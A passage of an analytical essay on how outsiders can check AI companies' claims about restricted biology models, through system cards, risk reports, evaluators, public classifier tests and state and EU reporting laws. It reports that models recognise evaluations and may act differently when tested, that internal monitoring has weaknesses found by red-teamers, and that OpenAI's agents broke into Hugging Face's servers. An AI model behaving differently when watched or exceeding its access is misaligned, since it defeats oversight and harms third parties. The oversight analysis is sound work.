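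The companies' best reply is that their public models are already very capable. In its July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model matched or beat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many tests. It also gave Opus 5 the raw instrument files from a contract laboratory's routine check on a chemical. In 23 minutes, the model worked out how many hydrogen atoms each signal represented, and a parallel analysis put the sample's purity at 96.4 percent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33 percent. The laboratory's report had taken four days, mostly because samples wait in a queue, and a chemist with Opus 5 could have had the answer the same morning.

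This reply creates a dilemma for Anthropic. If Opus is nearly as good as Mythos at biology, scientists lose little when Fable is blocked, but so does someone who wants a weapon. If Mythos is much better, the block protects more, but scientists also lose more. The block can protect a lot at little loss to scientists only if the two models are close on ordinary research and far apart on the work that matters most for weapons. Anthropic may believe something like this, since it wrote in its June system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But the published comparisons mostly cover harmless tasks such as binder design and data analysis, where the gap is modest. Scientists who lose access because of a larger gap elsewhere have to trust Anthropic that it exists.

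## How outsiders can assess the arrangement

Outsiders can check some of the companies' claims about restricted biology models and the work done with them. Splitting the claims into five questions helps, because different people hold the evidence for each.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Are the dangerous abilities real? | Results of weapons-related tests on a model without its safeguards, with details of how the testers ran them | The companies, evaluators such as SecureBio, and government institutes |
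| Do the blocks work? | How often the classifier blocks harmless requests, and how often it misses harmful ones | Any user can measure the first rate. The companies and the people they invite to attack the classifier know most about the second. |
| Do the companies approve applicants evenly? | Numbers of approvals and refusals by country and type of work, with reasons and waiting times | The companies, and possibly the US government for Anthropic's program |
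| Do the companies control internal use? | Lists of staff who work without blocks, logs of what they ask, and tests of the monitoring | The companies, and evaluators with enough access |
| Is the laboratory safe? | An inventory of organisms, plans for experiments, records of who approved them, and accident reports | The company that runs it, and inspectors for some of the records |

Companies have good reason to keep some information secret, such as a list of harmful requests that got past a classifier. Secrecy about how many laboratories applied for Mythos and how many Anthropic turned down is harder to justify.

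Outsiders have the least public evidence about how companies approve applications for access. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-Rosalind, organizations need an Enterprise or Business agreement to apply, and academic laboratories at US universities have a separate route. These rules show who may apply but not how OpenAI treats the applications.

A scientific society could collect that information by asking its members what they applied for, how long they waited and what the company decided. Rejected scientists would be more likely to reply, so the survey couldn't give a reliable refusal rate. But it could test for the conflict of interest from Anthropic's drug programs. If companies using AAV shells to treat muscular dystrophy waited much longer than companies using the same shells to treat eye diseases, commercial advantage would become a more plausible explanation, because the safety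 concerns would be similar.

### System cards

System cards are the main public source on models' dangerous abilities. The company usually chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which details to publish, but a careful reader can still find weaknesses.

MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 did not meet the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR agreed, but objected that the conclusion depended heavily on the judgment of possibly fewer than ten experts. Only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons.

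MCNAIR also questioned a test in which people and models design RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost $50 at Fable 5.1's price. MCNAIR estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing, so a determined team might get better results from Mythos 5.1 than it achieved in the test. Anthropic could settle this by publishing scores with different amounts of computing.

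The group's strongest criticism was that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a nearly final version to assess other dangers, such as autonomous behavior. An outside biologist with the full results could have checked whether the few experts' judgments were reasonable.

Test results may also be less reliable if a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of Anthropic's behavioral tests of Mythos 5.2, the company found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The system card gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. This matters when testing whether Claude refuses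 to help with a weapon, because a model might refuse in a test but help a real user.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind 5.5 omits results for abilities outside biology because OpenAI considered those abilities comparable to GPT-5.5's. Readers therefore have to consult the GPT-5.5 card as well.

### Risk reports and their reviewers

Risk reports can cover models that a company never releases, which would probably never get a system card. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2 and the eleven months in which contractors worked without biology classifiers, neither of which outsiders could have learned about from a product page.

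The report also contains estimates that readers can argue with. According to Zvi, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to make a novel weapon at 1 to 10 percent. It put the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10 percent too, and the chance that someone would then release the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 for a single group:

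0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002

The lowest figures give 1 in 200,000 for one group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches these figures for about ten such groups. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so the estimate leaves the size of the risk very uncertain. But a reader who thinks accidental release is more likely, as Zvi does, can change that number and see the effect. Raising the chance of release from 20 to 40 percent would double the top estimate to 1 in 25.

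The report covers events only up to 15 July, a month before publication. The public version also has redactions, and Zvi noticed a hint that Anthropic had removed at least one matter entirely. The hint was in Claude's review of the assessment, which Anthropic printed in the report. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but this review was useful because it pointed to a possible omission.

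Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members help choose the company's board and have no financial stake in it, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Zvi wrote. METR did review parts of the report, and the terms METR worked under improved over the fall.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Still, readers had to trust that Anthropic would also have allowed a more damaging review to be published.

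Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Outsiders can give more weight to a reviewer's agreement when the reviewer also publishes disagreements with the company that granted it access.

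METR's earlier work shows how much evidence the public doesn't see. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* of the February report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

These reviews cover AI research and models that act against their developers' wishes, so they are weak evidence about biology. SecureBio has more relevant expertise. MCNAIR wanted major releases to have an assessor who sees all the evidence behind a decision, can ask follow-up questions, and publishes a conclusion. It cited a SecureBio review of an earlier risk report as an example.

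### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so trusted outsiders should see the evidence and publish their reasoning.

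An evaluator inside the company could do more than any document to answer the question about internal use, for example by counting how many staff have biology blocks turned off or asking why the laboratory's scientists need that setting. A METR staff member has already attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and, according to Zvi, found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic knew about. Zvi also noted that the second stage of the monitoring cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems.

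Making evaluators independent is harder than giving them access. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR is a nonprofit, but Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt Claude. Accenture is large enough to withstand a dispute with Anthropic, but its team that works with Claude might want to avoid one.

An AI evaluator who studies chat logs may not recognize a badly maintained safety cabinet. Anthropic would also need to let a biosafety professional inspect the laboratory, and it is unclear whether any of its evaluators has that role.

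### Government testing and Mythos 5.1

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, usually with the developers' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of research on more than 30 systems, including their abilities in chemistry and biology.

Zvi concluded from the August risk report that the institute was also much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new ways around the company's classifiers. Anthropic has since built an automated system to find them. In October, according to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met its goal of having the system at least match the outsiders in its bug bounties, which pay people to find such weaknesses. It compared the system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Hundreds of people take part in the bounties, so the comparison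 was demanding, but it doesn't show whether the system also matches the institute.

In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) says this was the first time the company had done so. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model but gave access to similar American organizations. The institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model at around the same time.

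Anthropic's public explanation was a statement in its launch post that Mythos 5.1 would be limited to US organizations while the company worked with the US government on wider access. This is a better explanation for why British customers lacked the model than for why a government tester did. The summer's export controls may have made Anthropic cautious about sending the model to any foreign body, but the company did not say so. The British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

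The British government had not tested the abilities that Mythos gave its customers. This mattered for the public too, because anyone in Britain who got past Fable 5.1's safeguards would have had the same abilities.

The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic's figure, 43 percent, is far lower because it counts only cases in which the model's awareness affected a choice.

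The test shows that the institute regained access to Anthropic's strongest models before release, but it covered how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, so it isn't evidence that the biology safeguards work. The institute also warned that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Anthropic relies on this monitoring internally, so its internal controls may become less reliable even if the company changes nothing.

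### OpenAI's dismissals and contact with evaluators

Evaluators depend on staff who are willing to tell them where to look. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the company and the researchers disagree about why. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts.

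OpenAI said it fired the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. The researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

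Neither account concerns biology, and an outsider can't tell which is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator.

The case could still affect what evaluators learn about biology. A scientist at OpenAI who thinks a biology filter is failing may now check with a lawyer before mentioning it to SecureBio. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing its rules on what staff may tell evaluators, and evaluators could make private conversations with staff a condition of their work.

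There is also a dispute about who at OpenAI assesses such risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) followed an August Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts senior people are responsible for biology, but the accounts differ on whether a single team still exists.

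Legislators can ask questions too, but a letter doesn't force a company to answer. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a follow-up letter listing questions the company hadn't fully answered. One was whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. A legislator could ask equally precise questions about the laboratory, such as who approves its experiments.

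### A harmless test of the public blocks

Anyone with a Claude subscription can measure how often Fable sends ordinary biology questions to a weaker model, because Anthropic tells users when this happens. The result would be more informative than complaints on social media, which come mostly from people who have just had a question blocked.

The tester would collect 200 questions from school textbooks and public health websites, such as how vaccines work or what a high white blood cell count means. A biologist should remove anything about making, altering or spreading a dangerous organism or toxin. The questions should be mostly elementary or clinical, since Fable passes professional research to Opus by design. The set must then stay the same between runs, or the tester couldn't tell a change in Fable from a change in the test.

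The tester should ask each question in a new conversation with memory turned off, and record the date, the product, the model version, the type of account and whether a fallback occurred. The tester should also report results from Anthropic's app and the API separately, because the two can handle flagged requests differently.

If 20 of the 200 questions triggered a fallback, the rate would be 10 percent. The usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error is:

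1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200) = 0.042

So the margin is about 4.2 percentage points either way, and the true rate for questions of this kind is probably between 5.8 and 14.2 percent. At a rate of 50 percent, the margin would be 6.9 points. The formula fails when there are no fallbacks, but a common rule of thumb, 3 ÷ 200, gives an upper limit of about 1.5 percent for the true rate.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which questions the tester picked. A set with too many questions about viruses would give a misleading rate however large it was. Asking each question three times would show whether the classifier is consistent, but the sample size would still be 200 questions, not 600.

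Changes are easier to detect when the tester reuses the same questions. Suppose the next version of Fable triggers 10 fallbacks instead of 20. With different questions, the drop of 5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 5.1 points and could be chance. With the same questions, the tester can look at those whose result changed. If 12 went from fallback to answer and only 2 went the other way, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1 time in 77. A change as large as the one Anthropic reported in August would reduce 20 fallbacks to about 3, which would be obvious.

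Comparisons with ChatGPT need more care because a tester may have to judge whether an answer is a refusal or just vague. Ideally, two people who don't know which company's model wrote the answer would make that judgment. The tester could then compare how often each product fails to help, but not how often each company's classifier makes a mistake.

This test can't measure protection against dangerous requests. If Anthropic switched off the classifier, Fable would answer all 200 questions and get a perfect score. Measuring protection would require the tester to ask for dangerous help and see how much Fable provided. That would break the company's rules and, if the requests succeeded, give the tester dangerous information. Only evaluators who have permission and a secure place to keep the results should do it.

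Misuse reports don't fill this gap either. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that the company detected in its own data. It leaves out any cases the company missed, so a rise in published cases could result from more misuse or better detection.

### Permits, job notices and publications

Records about the laboratory exist outside the company, though most concern ordinary hazards. A laboratory in California usually needs building and fire permits, and must give a local agency an inventory of hazardous chemicals above certain amounts. Someone who knows the address can request many of these records. They may show how much solvent is in the building, but probably not which gene a scientist plans to alter.

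Outsiders could learn more if Anthropic registered a biosafety committee with the NIH, which lets private companies do so voluntarily. The NIH publishes information about registered committees and, since June 2025, has required them to post their meeting minutes, so outsiders could read roughly what the committee had approved. Finding no registration would prove less, because a company can have a committee without registering it. The government doesn't publish which laboratories have registered to keep the most dangerous pathogens, so outsiders can't use that list to confirm that Anthropic has none.

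Job notices show which skills a company wants, often months before it announces results. A notice for someone with experience handling high-containment viruses would be hard to reconcile with the work Anthropic has described. A notice for a biosafety officer would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show whether the officer would have the power to stop an experiment.

Scientific publications give the most detail about individual experiments. A good methods section names the organisms, cells and equipment, which lets a specialist judge whether the work is suitable for biosafety level 2. When scientists put raw data in public databases, others can also check the results. But companies choose what to publish, and failed or confidential projects may never appear, so a record of harmless published experiments doesn't show that all of a laboratory's work was harmless.

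### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all relate to internal deployment. None of them would be enough on its own for the public to learn which Anthropic or OpenAI employees can use a model without biology blocks.

California's law is the most direct. It applies in full to developers that have trained a very large model and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which includes both companies. The frameworks these developers publish must cover internal use. Under the law, catastrophic risks include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

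The required summaries of risk assessments of internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't get them through a records request. So the state can learn things that customers and rival scientists can't, but it receives only summaries, and only of assessments that the company decided to make.

The law requires a company to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model to anyone outside the company, even if only approved users get access. Anthropic must therefore publish one for Mythos, which few people can use, but not for Model 2, which stays inside the company. Anthropic disclosed more about Model 2 than this part of the law required.

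The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident mostly covers actual harm, loss of control, and models that deceive their developers. Eleven months of missing biology classifiers would probably not count, since Anthropic found no resulting harm. A company can therefore have a serious safeguard failure without a legal duty to report it as an incident.

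SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives outsiders a little more reason to trust the risk reports. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so a bench scientist in Anthropic's laboratory might have to rely on California's general whistleblower protections.

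**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. Like that law, it requires companies to submit summaries of risks from internal use, which will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The public will probably learn little more about internal biology work than it does under California's law.

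**The European code of practice** is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models by the time the model goes on the European market. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models, and how the risks and safeguards differ between versions. In principle, this should give European officials a direct comparison of Fable and Mythos.

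The code is weaker for models that stay inside the company. The AI Act mainly regulates models on the European market, so a model used only by Anthropic's staff in California would probably fall outside most of it. Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish summaries of their reports only when doing so helps to assess or reduce risks, so much of the comparison may be available only to the AI Office.

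All three sets of rules concern AI models. They don't require a company to list the organisms in its freezers or name the person who approves its experiments.

### The five questions applied to Anthropic and OpenAI

In the table, "public" means an outsider could answer the question from published evidence. "Partly public" means published evidence answers some of it, and "undisclosed" means the evidence needed to answer it isn't publicly available.

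| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Are the dangerous abilities real? | **Partly public.** System cards give test results, but few experts did the grading, and the most sensitive details are secret. | **Partly public.** OpenAI publishes its risk ratings, and SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its biology filters off. |
| Do the blocks work? | **Partly public.** Users can see fallbacks on harmless questions, but not how many harmful requests get through. | **Partly public.** Users can count refusals of harmless questions, but can't measure how many harmful requests get through. |
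| Does the company approve applicants evenly? | **Undisclosed.** Anthropic has described its program but not its refusals or waiting times. | **Undisclosed.** OpenAI explains how to apply but not how applicants fare. |
| Does the company control internal use? | **Partly public.** Anthropic has described its monitoring and several failures, but not which staff can turn off the biology blocks. | **Undisclosed.** It is unclear which staff can turn off the biology filters for everyday research. |
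| Is the laboratory safe? | **Partly public.** Anthropic reports biosafety levels 1 and 2 and no human pathogens, but not who reviews its experiments. | **Partly public.** OpenAI's experiment took place at Ginkgo with a harmless protein and published methods. Less is known about safety checks on any later work. |
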